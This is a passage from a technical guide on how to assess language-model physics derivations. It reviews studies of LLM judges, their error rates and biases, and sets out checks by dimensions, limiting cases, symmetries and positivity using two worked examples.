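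The same arithmetic applies to judges. A judge who wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps would find at least one "error" in a third of correct 20-step derivations, if the false alarms are independent. Rejecting a derivation after any objection would discard a lot of good work. It is better to settle the earliest objection, by reworking the step or testing it in some other way, before moving on to the next.

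Expert graders can apply this marking scheme consistently. When two of them marked the same 400 PhysElite responses, their agreement rate was 0.95, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for pairs of model judges. But olympiad problems have known solutions and fairly standard methods, so experts who agree on them may not agree about a derivation for an open problem.

### Scoring against a graph of formulas

PRISM-Physics (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks in the Yale audit, uses software to score steps. A language model first turned each reference solution into a graph of formulas, with an arrow from each formula to those that depend on it. The software extracts the formulas from a solver's attempt and looks for equivalent ones in the graph. To test whether two equations are equivalent, it gives random values to all variables but one, solves both equations for the remaining variable,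 and compares the results. It repeats this at least ten times with new values.

Each match earns credit for the matching formula and for every formula that it depends on. If F is the set of formulas in the graph, M is the set of matches and Anc(M) is everything they depend on, the score is

S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|.

A graph for example B might contain six formulas: the amplitude, its square, the momentum p, the sum over directions before halving, the rate Γ, and the lifetime. The flawed derivation matches the first four and scores 67%. A solver who writes down the correct lifetime with no working scores 100%, because the lifetime depends on all the other formulas. Zhao and colleagues deliberately instructed the model that built the graphs to make sure a correct final answer earned full marks. The score therefore can't show whether a solver reached a correct formula by bad reasoning.

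To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues had experts mark 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. They compared the experts' ranking with the software's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no correlation. The software scored 0.346. If there were no ties, it agreed with the experts on which of two solutions was better in about two thirds of pairs. A language model that only judged solutions right or wrong scored 0.294. The software did better, but not well enough to decide individual cases.

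The graph can also contain a bad step. In an example that Zhao and colleagues print in full, a charge distribution produces an electric field of strength A·exp(−br)/r, directed away from the origin. The task is to find the charge density and the total charge. The density is proportional to the divergence of the field, which measures how much field flows out of each point. Formula 10 of the reference solution gives the divergence correctly as

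A·exp(−br)/r² − Ab·exp(−br)/r.

Formula 12 then replaces this with −Ab·exp(−br)/r² plus a term for a point charge at the origin. The graph has arrows to formula 12 from formulas 10 and 11, but it does not follow from the earlier formulas. It would be right for a field of strength A·exp(−br)/r², which also fits the unit given for A, so an exponent is probably missing from the question. A solver who worked correctly from the printed question would get a density that doesn't match formula 12. The total charge is zero for either field, so checking it would not expose the problem. The graph has no loops, and the solution would still do well on logical flow.

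None of this scoring is possible on an open problem, because there is no reference solution to turn into a graph. A grader can still graph the derivation itself to plan the checking. In the 12-step derivation, steps 10 to 12 depend on step 9, so if step 9 is in doubt, they are too, but steps 1 to 8 remain usable.

### Steps that the derivation leaves out

Marking the steps on the page cannot reveal a step that is missing. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, studied this using 12 questions about quantum field theory and string theory. Each question concerns a statement that specialists often repeat without giving the full argument, such as why T-duality, a symmetry of string theory, exchanges a string's momentum with the number of times it winds around a small dimension. Ten models answered the questions, and graders assessed each answer at five levels:

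| Level | What the answer must do | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | state a correct conclusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | identify the key concepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | connect them in a chain of reasoning | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 | supply the steps that experts usually omit | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 4 | add further insight (a bonus level) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

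The largest drop in scores before the bonus level comes between presenting a chain of reasoning and filling in its missing steps. GPT-5.2's score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls only from 1.00 to 0.92. Newer models have replaced both, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. It suggests that a judge who looks for a connected argument, as SCALAR's flow criterion requires, will pass many answers that lack an essential step.

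The numbers are rough. With 12 questions, each answer is worth 0.08, and the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent, with seven GPT-5.2 answers at Level 3 in the main table but a total of eight in the breakdown by question type. Yu and colleagues describe the grading only as expert annotation and do not report how many people graded the answers or how often they agreed.

One of the paper's examples also shows that a derivation can include a step and still get it wrong. The question asks why U(1) Chern–Simons theory, which describes particles confined to a plane and depends on a whole number k, can be bosonic only when k is even. A theory is bosonic if its definition does not need the extra geometric structure that fermions require. The usual argument depends on "transparent" particles. Carrying one particle around another generally multiplies the quantum state by a phase factor, and a particle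 is transparent if that factor is 1 for every partner. When k is odd, the theory contains a transparent fermion, so it cannot be bosonic.

GPT-4.1 identified the particle of charge k and showed that it is a fermion when k is odd. It did not mention transparency, so the graders passed it at Level 2 and failed it at Level 3. GPT-5.2 did explain transparency, and Yu and colleagues present its answer as an example of success at Level 3. But the answer they print identifies the wrong particle, the one with charge (k+1)/2, as transparent. The same answer gives exp(2πi·nm/k) as the factor for carrying charge n around charge m. For k = 3, the particle has charge 2, and carrying it around a particle of charge 1 gives exp(4πi/3), which is not 1, so it is not transparent. GPT-4.1's particle is transparent by the same formula, since n = k always gives a factor of 1.

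The answer with the wrong particle received the higher grade because it included the step the graders were looking for. The rigour criterion has the same weakness, but here the graders were experts who knew the correct argument. Substituting one small value of k would have exposed the mistake.

The graders also had, in effect, an answer key for the reasoning, which is not available on an open problem. For each question, Yu and colleagues listed in advance what an answer must contain at Levels 1 to 3, including the omitted step. Someone judging a new derivation has to find where a step is missing before asking whether the solver could supply it.

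When a derivation skips a step, it is often worth asking the solver to supply it. Yu and colleagues tested ten models on a question about two apparently contradictory statements on anomalies, which are certain ways a symmetry can fail in quantum theory, then added a hint to consider whether "anomaly" meant the same thing in both. Seven models scored higher with the hint, including Qwen3.5, which rose from 0 to 4 out of 5. Two scored the same, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 3 to 1. A gap in a derivation may therefore mean only that the solver treated the step as unnecessary. The grader has to check the reply as carefully as the original derivation, because a model can fill a gap with something false.

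## Using a language model as the judge

The judge applying these criteria is usually a language model, because experts are slow and expensive. A judge is "blind" if it is given the question and the derivation but no reference answer. Judges are always blind on open problems, since no reference answer exists.

### What to ask for

The simplest approach is to ask the judge for a single score. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) prompts a blind judge for a brief comment and a score from 1 to 5, where a 4 allows "minor algebra/unit issues". Example B's 12-step derivation fails to halve the sum over directions. A judge that missed this mistake would give the derivation a 5, and one that noticed the extra factor of two but thought it minor could give it a 4.

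SCALAR uses six scores instead. Splitting the judgement this way does not seem to make it more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways for models to score open-ended answers without a reference, on four sets of expert-graded answers. A single rubric reduced the error most, and scoring each criterion separately did consistently worse than simpler methods.

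Model judges also agree less with human graders on finer scales. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, grade short science answers. It matched the human label 76% of the time with two categories and 57% with five. Some drop is inevitable with more categories, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

People have similar trouble with vague criteria. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which six annotators examined 18 physics solutions written by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They also rated each solution's coherence, but 92% of the ratings were identical, so the team dropped the question. SCALAR's "logical flow" may have the same problem, since current models seldom write anything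 incoherent.

It is therefore better to ask a judge whether the derivation contains an error, and where the first one is.

### The Durham marking study

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human markers at Durham University. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. A "committee" mark was the average of all five judges' marks.

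The judges marked answers to 771 university exam questions, mostly worth 3 to 6 marks, and to 1,151 "curriculum" questions from school exams and textbooks, mostly worth 1 or 2. They marked the exam answers blind. They marked the curriculum answers three times, once blind, once with the correct solution and once with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct answer, for example by doubling it or flipping its sign.

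Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of answers by quality matches the human markers' ranking. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Material | What the judges had | Committee's average error, as a share of the marks | Rank correlation, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 exam answers | no solution | 0.216 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 curriculum answers | no solution | 0.127 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
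| | correct solution | 0.083 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| | false solution | 0.316 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | no guidance | 0.134 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| | guidance and five graded examples | 0.032 | −0.02 to 0.11 |

On the structured questions, every judge's blind marks had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the human marks. If the marks followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that the judge and the human put about 73% of pairs of answers in the same order. That is good enough to rank derivations but not to decide whether a particular one is right. On the exam answers, which most resemble derivations, the committee was off by about one mark on a five-mark question.

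Judges marked much more harshly when they were given a false solution. On the 652 curriculum answers that human markers had given full marks, blind judges took away 4% to 12% of the marks, but judges with a false solution took away 29% to 60%. Some of this may be because the judges were following the prompt, which told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution. The false solutions affected the order of the answers less than the marks.

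The essay results show how misleading a small average error can be. With graded examples, the committee's marks were within about 3 points of the human average on a 100-point scale, while two human markers typically differed by about 7. But the judges' ranking of the essays was still close to random, because the examples had shown them what marks are usual without showing them which essays were better.

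The human markers did not agree on the essays either. The average rank correlation between two of them was 0.054, so there was no stable human ranking for a judge to match. On the curriculum questions, all three markers gave the same mark in 76.7% of cases, two agreed in 20.5%, and all three differed in 2.8%. Only the person who set each exam question marked the answers to it, so the level of agreement between markers on the exam is unknown.

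All the curriculum answers came from GPT-3.5, as did 355 of the exam answers, and GPT-4 wrote the other 416. These are old models, and their mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current ones. Even so, all five blind judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. In one of them, GPT-3.5 had to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. It correctly calculated the weight of the water, 4.2 × 10⁶ newtons, but left out the pressure of the air above it, which brings the total to 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons.

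### Finding errors in newer models' work

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues used stronger solvers: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 237 in all. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, language models checked all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 237, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning.

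Eight other judges, or seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions, then looked for the first false step. These are the blind results for six of them:

| Judge | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 (little reasoning allowed) | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 62% |
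| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost every flawed solution because it found fault with nearly every solution, correct or not. The share of flawed solutions a judge catches is therefore little evidence of its reliability unless its rate of false rejections is also known.

The first column makes the judges look slightly worse than they are, because most of the errors in the 24 solutions with correct answers did not affect the conclusion. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed about one in six solutions with wrong answers, which could still be too many on an open problem. If 80% of attempts were wrong and Fable 5 kept the same error rates, it would accept about 134 wrong attempts and 192 right ones out of 1,000, so about 40% of the derivations it accepted would be wrong.

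Locating the error is harder than detecting it. On average, blind judges named the exact first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions. The correct location is itself uncertain, though, since two human annotators in the pilot chose the same step 43% of the time, and the same step or an adjacent one 64% of the time.

### What a reference answer changes

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues also gave their judges the same solutions with and without the correct answer, a comparison the SCALAR study lacks. They scored each judge by averaging the share of flawed solutions it caught and the share of sound ones it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' mean score was 64% without the answer and 80% with it. A program that only checked each final answer against the correct one would have scored 89%.

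Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, the share fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). There is no sign that the answer helped the judges check an argument whose conclusion was right, though the sample is small.

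The researchers then gave seven of the judges false answers and told them the answers were known to be correct. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of solutions that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83% when blind to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84% to 27%. The seven judges had found the exact error in 177 cases when blind, but given the false answer, they accepted the solution in 98 of those cases.

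When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, the judges also flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often, usually blaming a particular step in the reasoning. In example B, a judge given a lifetime of 157 may accept the missing factor of 1/2 and may report a nonexistent mistake in a derivation that gets 314.

Even when there is no answer key, a grader may want to show the judge a published conjecture or another model's result. If that result is wrong, the judge may grade less accurately than it would have without seeing it.

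Evidence from mathematical proofs suggests that model judges working without a reference answer can be too generous. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 competition proofs by language models from 0 to 7, then tested six model judges. Without a reference, OpenAI's o3 gave 0.92 points too many on average, and the older GPT-4o gave 2.6 too many. o3 was most generous to the worst proofs, giving 1.7 points too many where the experts gave 0 to 2.

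o3's average bias disappeared when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem. The marking scheme helped more than the solution did. An open problem has no marking scheme, but a grader can list the places where mistakes are likely. For a decay like example B, the list would include identical particles and the normalisation of μ.

### One judge or a panel

The choice of judge can greatly change the pass rate, as it did on SCALAR's third problem, which comes from Polchinski's textbook *String Theory*. The task is to work out how several operators in a string theory behave when lengths are rescaled, then repeat the calculation in a variant of the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted it in 300 runs. About 1% of the runs passed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and 31% passed when Niarchos and colleagues had QwQ-32B score the same transcripts. Both judges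 had the reference solution and the same rubric.

At least one of the two judges must be badly wrong. QwQ accepted about 30% of the failed runs if Sonnet's verdicts are right, and Sonnet rejected about 97% of the successful runs if QwQ's are right. The question states some of the results to be confirmed, so a judge has to decide whether the model actually derived them. This may leave more room for disagreement than comparing one formula with another. Niarchos and colleagues chose QwQ as their common judge because its scores broadly agreed with their manual review, but they do not publish error rates for either judge on this problem.

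The choice of judge also affected comparisons between models. QwQ passed the larger of two DeepSeek models more often than the smaller one, but this ranking became unreliable when the larger DeepSeek model was the judge.

Averaging several gradings removes some of the noise. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a single grading by a small Nemotron model was far from the human grade for about 8 of 90 proofs. Averaging five gradings by Nemotron helped, and adding two Gemini models raised the correlation with human grades to about 0.8. All these judges had rubrics derived from reference solutions.

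A panel of judges can also vote. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof that passes unanimously is more likely to be correct than one that passes by majority, but requiring unanimity rejects more correct proofs (higher precision, lower recall). Someone who plans to build on a derivation will usually prefer unanimity.

Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In the Durham marking study, at most 499 of the curriculum answers earned less than full marks. Even if each of the five judges had wrongly given full marks to 40% of these, all five would have done so on only about five answers if their errors were independent. In fact, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that were worth nothing, so their errors were clearly correlated.

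Running the same judge repeatedly does not reveal mistakes that it makes consistently. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept only verdicts on which the runs agreed. At the strictest agreement threshold, the accuracy of simple right-or-wrong verdicts rose only from 77% to 81%, because most of the judge's mistakes were consistent.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues calculated that sending the 20% of curriculum answers with the most disagreement to a human would catch 59% of the committee's total error. Disagreement predicted error less well on exam answers, where the correlation was 0.40 instead of 0.85. The exam figure is probably somewhat lower because only one human marked each answer, but longer answers also give judges more legitimate reasons to differ.

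### Judging its own work

The evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points out of 7 too high, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 too high, and o3's with almost no bias. But o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low. In the Durham marking study, the judges gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones, although human markers had rated the two groups equally.

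A model could favour its own work because of its style, and hiding the author's name may not prevent this if the style is recognisable. A more serious problem for physics is that the model may make the same mistake twice. If it failed to account for identical particles when deriving a decay rate, it may miss the omission when grading the derivation. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers to a set of factual questions to be correct. When it could search for evidence, the figure fell to 64%, close to the result of comparing the answers with reference answers.

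A model that misses a mistake in its own derivation won't reliably catch it in a new conversation, because its knowledge is the same. Using a different model helps only if it doesn't share the mistake, so two models from the same company are a poor choice for a panel of judges.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

Several findings suggest that a model is a poor judge of problems it cannot solve. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, found that models that solved more text-based problems also made smaller errors when grading flawed handwritten solutions (a correlation of −0.68). They tested only a few models, and the correlation may arise because newer models are better at both tasks. In an earlier round, models were most lenient on electromagnetism, the subject on which they themselves performed worst. Without a mark scheme, GPT-4o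 gave such high marks that the line fitted to its scores predicts a mark of 92% for a solution that deserves zero.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper *No Free Labels*, which covers 1,200 model responses, similarly reports that judges did poorly on questions they could not answer. It also reports that human-written references greatly improved the judges' agreement with human annotators.

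One way to estimate how often a model is right is to collect many verdicts from a judge and correct them with a few trusted ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted verdicts needed by more than half. The theorem is about estimating averages and does not rule out a good verdict on a particular derivation.

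Refuting a derivation can be much easier than producing one, because a judge needs to find only one false step or impossible consequence, such as the turning point outside the gas's path in the PhysElite problem. Judging also may not always require the strongest solver. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that the best cheap judges did as well as frontier models on pass/fail verdicts, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

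A language model that is weak at solving physics problems can still make a valid objection to a derivation, and someone else can check that objection. But the model may approve a derivation only because it couldn't follow the difficult step, so a grader should take its objections seriously and give its approval little weight.

One possible remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before it reads the derivation. The judge then has its own answer to compare with, but the experiment with false answers suggests two risks. A judge whose answer is wrong may report errors in a correct derivation. If the judge and the derivation make the same mistake, their answers may match, and the judge may not look for the mistake. These are inferences, because none of these studies tests a judge that solves the problem first.

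It seems safer to have a separate model solve the problem, and to show its answer to the judge only after the judge has given a verdict without it. When Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tried this order with correct answers, the judges found the exact first error in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start. Since the separate model's answer might be wrong, the grader should keep both verdicts and rework the disputed step if they differ.

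### Working rules

1. **Hide the author's identity.** Remove the model's name and any comments about how confident it is, and choose a judge from a different company. Give the judge one derivation at a time. Donaldson and colleagues stopped grading solutions in batches because the first solution in a batch can set the standard for the others.

2. **Demand the location of the first error.** The judge should quote the step, say why it is false, and give the corrected version if it can. Because even experts often disagree about which step is the first to go wrong, the reason matters more than the step's number.

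3. **Get the blind verdict first.** Record it before showing the judge another model's answer or another judge's opinion. The same applies to people: *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes research in which people who saw a machine's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

4. **Repeat the grading.** Five runs from each of two or three different models will show how much of a verdict is chance. Use the same judges and versions for every derivation in a comparison. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same proofs 0.34 points more out of 7 than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

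5. **Report disagreement.** "Model A accepted it in five runs out of five, and model B rejected it in four out of five because of step 9" is more useful than an average score of 72. It tells the next person where to look, and a single valid objection is enough to sink a derivation that nine other runs accepted. Planting known errors in correct derivations can then show how often these judges miss a mistake.

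## Testing a result by dimensions, limits and symmetries

Every correct answer to a problem must meet certain conditions, which a grader can test without knowing the answer or relying on anyone's opinion of the derivation. For example, a decay rate can't be negative, and it must be zero if the particle is too light to decay. Most of these checks take minutes, so they should come before slower methods. If a result fails one, something is wrong. If it passes, the grader has ruled out only the mistakes that would have made it fail.

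### Programs whose correct output is unknown

Software engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. A test oracle is a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Many programs have no practical oracle, which is known as the "oracle problem". For example, if a program finds the shortest route through a large network, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists.

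Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing the relations that a program's outputs must satisfy. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a. A tester who knows neither correct length can still run the program in both directions, and if the lengths differ, the program is faulty. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues give the simpler example of a program for the sine function, which must return the same value for 12 and for π − 12.

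A program that returned twice the correct sine, or always returned zero, would also pass that test. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A relation that every correct answer satisfies, used as an oracle, is complete but usually not sound. It can accept wrong answers, but it won't reject correct ones if the tester has stated the relation correctly.

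Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how well such relations replace an oracle. They planted single faults in five programs, for which students proposed 99 relations in total. An average of three to six relations per program achieved at least 90% of the advantage that an oracle has over waiting for the program to crash. Nineteen relations reached that level alone, but 14 achieved less than a tenth of the advantage. The weakest groups tended to contain relations about the same property of the program, and Liu and colleagues recommend a diverse set.

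Physics formulas are probably harder than programs to test by comparing outputs. A swapped operator in a program tends to change some outputs more than others, which a comparison can reveal. But a missing factor of two in a formula changes every output by the same ratio, so any test that only checks whether two outputs are equal will miss it.

### Dimensions

To check dimensions, the grader works out the dimension of the required quantity from its definition and compares it with the formula's dimension. Terms in a sum must have the same dimension, and the argument of an exponential, a logarithm or a Bessel function must be dimensionless.

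In natural units, every dimension is a power of mass. The integral that defines D in example A contains d³p, with dimension mass³, and 1/E, with dimension mass⁻¹, so D has dimension mass². The formula mK₁(mr)/(4π²r) has the same dimension, because m and 1/r each have the dimension of mass and mr is a pure number. In example B, the rate μ²/M must have the dimension of mass, because a rate is an inverse time. It does, since μ has the dimension of mass.

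The grader must know the dimensions of the inputs, which are not always obvious. For example, the strength of an interaction between four φ particles is a pure number, and a grader who assumed that μ is also a pure number would reject the correct rate.

Natural units also make the check weaker. In SI units, the powers of mass, length and time must all match, but in natural units only one power must match, so a formula with a momentum in place of an energy passes. A grader can recover the stronger test by restoring the missing factors of ħ and c. If a model does this, its conversion also needs checking. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists mixing SI and natural units among the errors that models make.

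A grader can't read the dimensions of a result given as a computer program, but can test how its output scales. Doubling every mass and halving every length should multiply D by four. At m = 2 and r = ½, the correct formula gives 0.0610, four times its value at m = r = 1.

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort models' wrong answers to 520 questions on condensed matter physics. Unit errors made up less than 2% of the total. Misused concepts accounted for more than half of the errors in several models, and mathematical or logical mistakes typically for another 20% to 30%. A dimensional check can catch more than the unit errors, because an algebra slip that loses a factor of M also leaves the wrong dimensions. But it often misses misused concepts, which can lead to a formula with the right dimensions.

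### Limiting cases

A limiting case is a special or extreme value of a parameter at which the result is already known. The grader should write down the expected result before evaluating the formula there, because someone who sees the formula's answer first can easily convince themselves it is right.

In example A, the useful limit is m = 0, where the correct result, 1/(4π²r²), can be derived without the momentum integral. At spacelike distance, D obeys the same equation as the static potential of a unit point source in four-dimensional space. A sphere of radius r in that space has surface area 2π²r³, so the field strength is 1/(2π²r³), by the argument that gives the inverse-square law in three dimensions. The corresponding potential is 1/(4π²r²). K₁(z) approaches 1/z when z is small, so the formula under test, mK₁(mr)/(4π²r), has the right limit.

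The expected value in a limit check should come from a source other than the integral the solver was given. Niarchos and colleagues reproduce example A in an appendix that prints the integral with 1/E instead of 1/(2E), although the reference result in the same paper belongs to 1/(2E). A solver who evaluated the printed integral correctly would get mK₁(mr)/(2π²r), twice the reference. A grader who took the massless limit of the same integral would get 1/(2π²r²), which matches the solver's answer in that limit. If the models in the study received the problem in this form, some of their failures on example A may have been correct evaluations of a misprinted integral.

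In example B, the obvious limit is the threshold M = 2m. There Φ has just enough mass to create the two φ particles, with no energy left to move them apart, so the rate must be zero. A better-informed grader can also test how the rate approaches zero. Just above the threshold, the rate should be proportional to the momentum p of the products, so four times as much leftover energy should roughly double the rate.

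Some correct results fail a limit that looks reasonable. In the simplest theory of gravity with a massive graviton, if the coupling is set to reproduce Newton's law, light bends by three quarters of the amount general relativity predicts, however small the graviton's mass is. A grader who expected Einstein's value in the massless limit would reject a correct calculation. To use a limit as a test, the grader therefore has to know that the limit is smooth as well as what value to expect.

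Models can evaluate limits when told which to take, but Lu and colleagues judge that models are still poor at choosing useful special cases themselves. Their judgment comes from a position paper and is based mostly on earlier models, so the newest ones may be better at this.

### Symmetries and conservation laws

A symmetry is a change to the problem that must leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. A grader can test a result by making the change, recomputing the answer, and checking that it matches what the symmetry predicts.

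Relativity requires D to depend only on the spacelike distance r. Two simultaneous points a distance 1 apart have r = 1. So do two points 5/4 apart in space and 3/4 apart in time, because (5/4)² − (3/4)² = 1. A formula for D that gives different values for these two pairs is wrong. In example B, replacing the field Φ with −Φ changes nothing physical but turns μ into −μ, so the rate can't contain an odd power of μ.

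Symmetry checks also work for numerical results. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) shows the output of several AI systems asked to simulate electrons in a bowl-shaped trap. The trap is symmetric about its centre, but one system's electron density was off-centre, so the plot alone showed that the simulation had gone wrong.

Conservation laws provide a similar check. The grader adds up a conserved quantity before and after a process, or in two descriptions of the same system, and compares the totals. Conservation of electric charge leads to equations between amplitudes called Ward identities. SCALAR's Judge has a separate error flag for violations of these identities, and others for wrong limits, broken positivity and missing counting factors.

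In frontier research, such comparisons can be the main evidence for a claim. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) automates them for Seiberg duality, the idea that two different theories of particles can describe the same physics at low energy. Nobody has proved this in general, but if two theories are dual, certain sums over their particles must agree. One of these sums, which uses a conserved charge R, adds N² − 1 for a force with N "colours" and (R − 1)³ for each kind of matter particle, counting each colour separately.

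In a standard example, the first theory has three colours and 30 kinds of matter particle with R = 2/5. Its sum is 8 + 30 × (−0.6)³ = 1.52. The second theory has two colours, 20 kinds of particle with R = 3/5, and 25 colourless kinds with R = 4/5. Its sum is 3 + 20 × (−0.4)³ + 25 × (−0.2)³, which is also 1.52. A derivation that omitted the 25 colourless kinds would get 1.72 and fail.

The two lists agree to the last digit despite being so different, but the sum depends only on the lists and would be the same if the derivation had the wrong sign in one of the interactions. Yu's software therefore runs several other checks. A claim that passes them all receives a certificate stating only that the software found none of the inconsistencies it tested for.

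### Positivity

Rates, probabilities and averages of squares can't be negative, and a probability can't exceed 1. The grader needs to know which quantities have such bounds and for which parameter values they hold.

In example A, D must be positive at short distances because the field has almost the same value at both points, so D is close to the average of a square. A derivation that lost a sign and ended with −mK₁(mr)/(4π²r) would fail this test.

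Correct algebra can still give a negative rate. Physicists often calculate a rate as the first few terms of a series, and the sum of those terms can be negative where the series converges badly. The approximation has failed there, and the grader should check whether the derivation was presented as valid in that range.

### Substituting into the governing equation

Testing a solution is often much easier than finding one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that solves the linear equations Ax = b. The tester multiplies the proposed x by A and checks whether the result is b. In physics, the grader needs to know the governing equation and be able to differentiate the result. Software can do the differentiation. *fieldsmith* (2026), a library for classical field theory, can test whether a proposed solution satisfies the field equations and whether a current is conserved.

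For example A, the equation is

D'' + 3D'/r − m²D = 0,

where primes stand for derivatives with respect to r. Substituting mK₁(mr)/(4π²r) makes the left side zero at every r > 0.

Unlike the test of Ax = b, this one can't detect a wrong overall factor. If a program returns 2x instead of x, multiplying by A gives 2b, which reveals the error. In the field equation, the terms sum to zero and each contains D exactly once, so they still sum to zero if D is doubled. To determine the factor, the grader has to include the point source at r = 0, as the massless limit does.

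The rate in example B has no comparable equation to substitute it into, because it comes from squaring an amplitude and summing over outcomes.

### Planted errors in the two examples

Planting mistakes in examples A and B shows which checks catch which errors. These five wrong formulas for D all look plausible. The correct formula gives D = 0.0152 at m = r = 1.

| Formula for D | D at m = r = 1 | Dimensions | Exponential fall-off | Field equation | Massless limit |
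|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mK₁(mr)/(2π²r) | 0.0305 | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| m²K₀(mr)/(4π²) | 0.0107 | passes | passes | **fails** | **fails** |
| exp(−mr)/(4π²r²) | 0.0093 | passes | passes | **fails** | passes |
| mI₁(mr)/(4π²r) | 0.0143 | passes | **fails** | passes | **fails** |
| K₁(mr)/(4π²r) | 0.0152 | **fails** | passes | passes | **fails** |

The first formula has the prefactor that results from using 1/E. The second has the wrong Bessel function. It gives −0.030 instead of zero when substituted into the field equation at m = r = 1, and it vanishes in the massless limit. It passes the fall-off test only because that test ignores the power of r. At large distances the correct D behaves like exp(−mr)/r^(3/2), while this formula behaves like exp(−mr)/r^(1/2), so a grader who knew the correct power could reject it there too.

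The third formula is a guess someone might make by multiplying the massless result by an exponential. It passes the massless limit because the exponential is 1 when m = 0, so this limit does not test how the mass enters. The fourth uses I₁, which solves the same equation as K₁ but grows with distance. At m = r = 1 the fourth formula is only 6% too small.

The last formula is missing a factor of m but still gives the right number in the table because m is 1. Test values of 0 and 1 hide many mistakes, so less convenient values such as m = 1.7 and r = 0.6 are safer.

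No single check catches all five errors, but the four together determine D. Relativity requires D to depend only on r, so every solution of the field equation is a combination of K₁(mr)/r and I₁(mr)/r. The requirement that D fall off at large r rules out the I₁ term. Dimensions require the remaining coefficient to be m times a pure number, and the massless limit sets that number to 1/(4π²). A grader who has confirmed all four has in effect derived the answer, so its correctness no longer depends on the solver's steps.

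The checks are much less powerful in example B. The correct rate at μ = 1, M = 10 and m = 3 is 0.00318.

| Mistake in Γ | Γ | Dimensions | Positivity | Zero at M = 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/M missing from the prefactor | 0.0318 | **fails** | passes | passes |
| √(1 − m²/M²) instead of √(1 − 4m²/M²) | 0.00380 | passes | passes | **fails** |
| square root missing | 0.00255 | passes | passes | passes |
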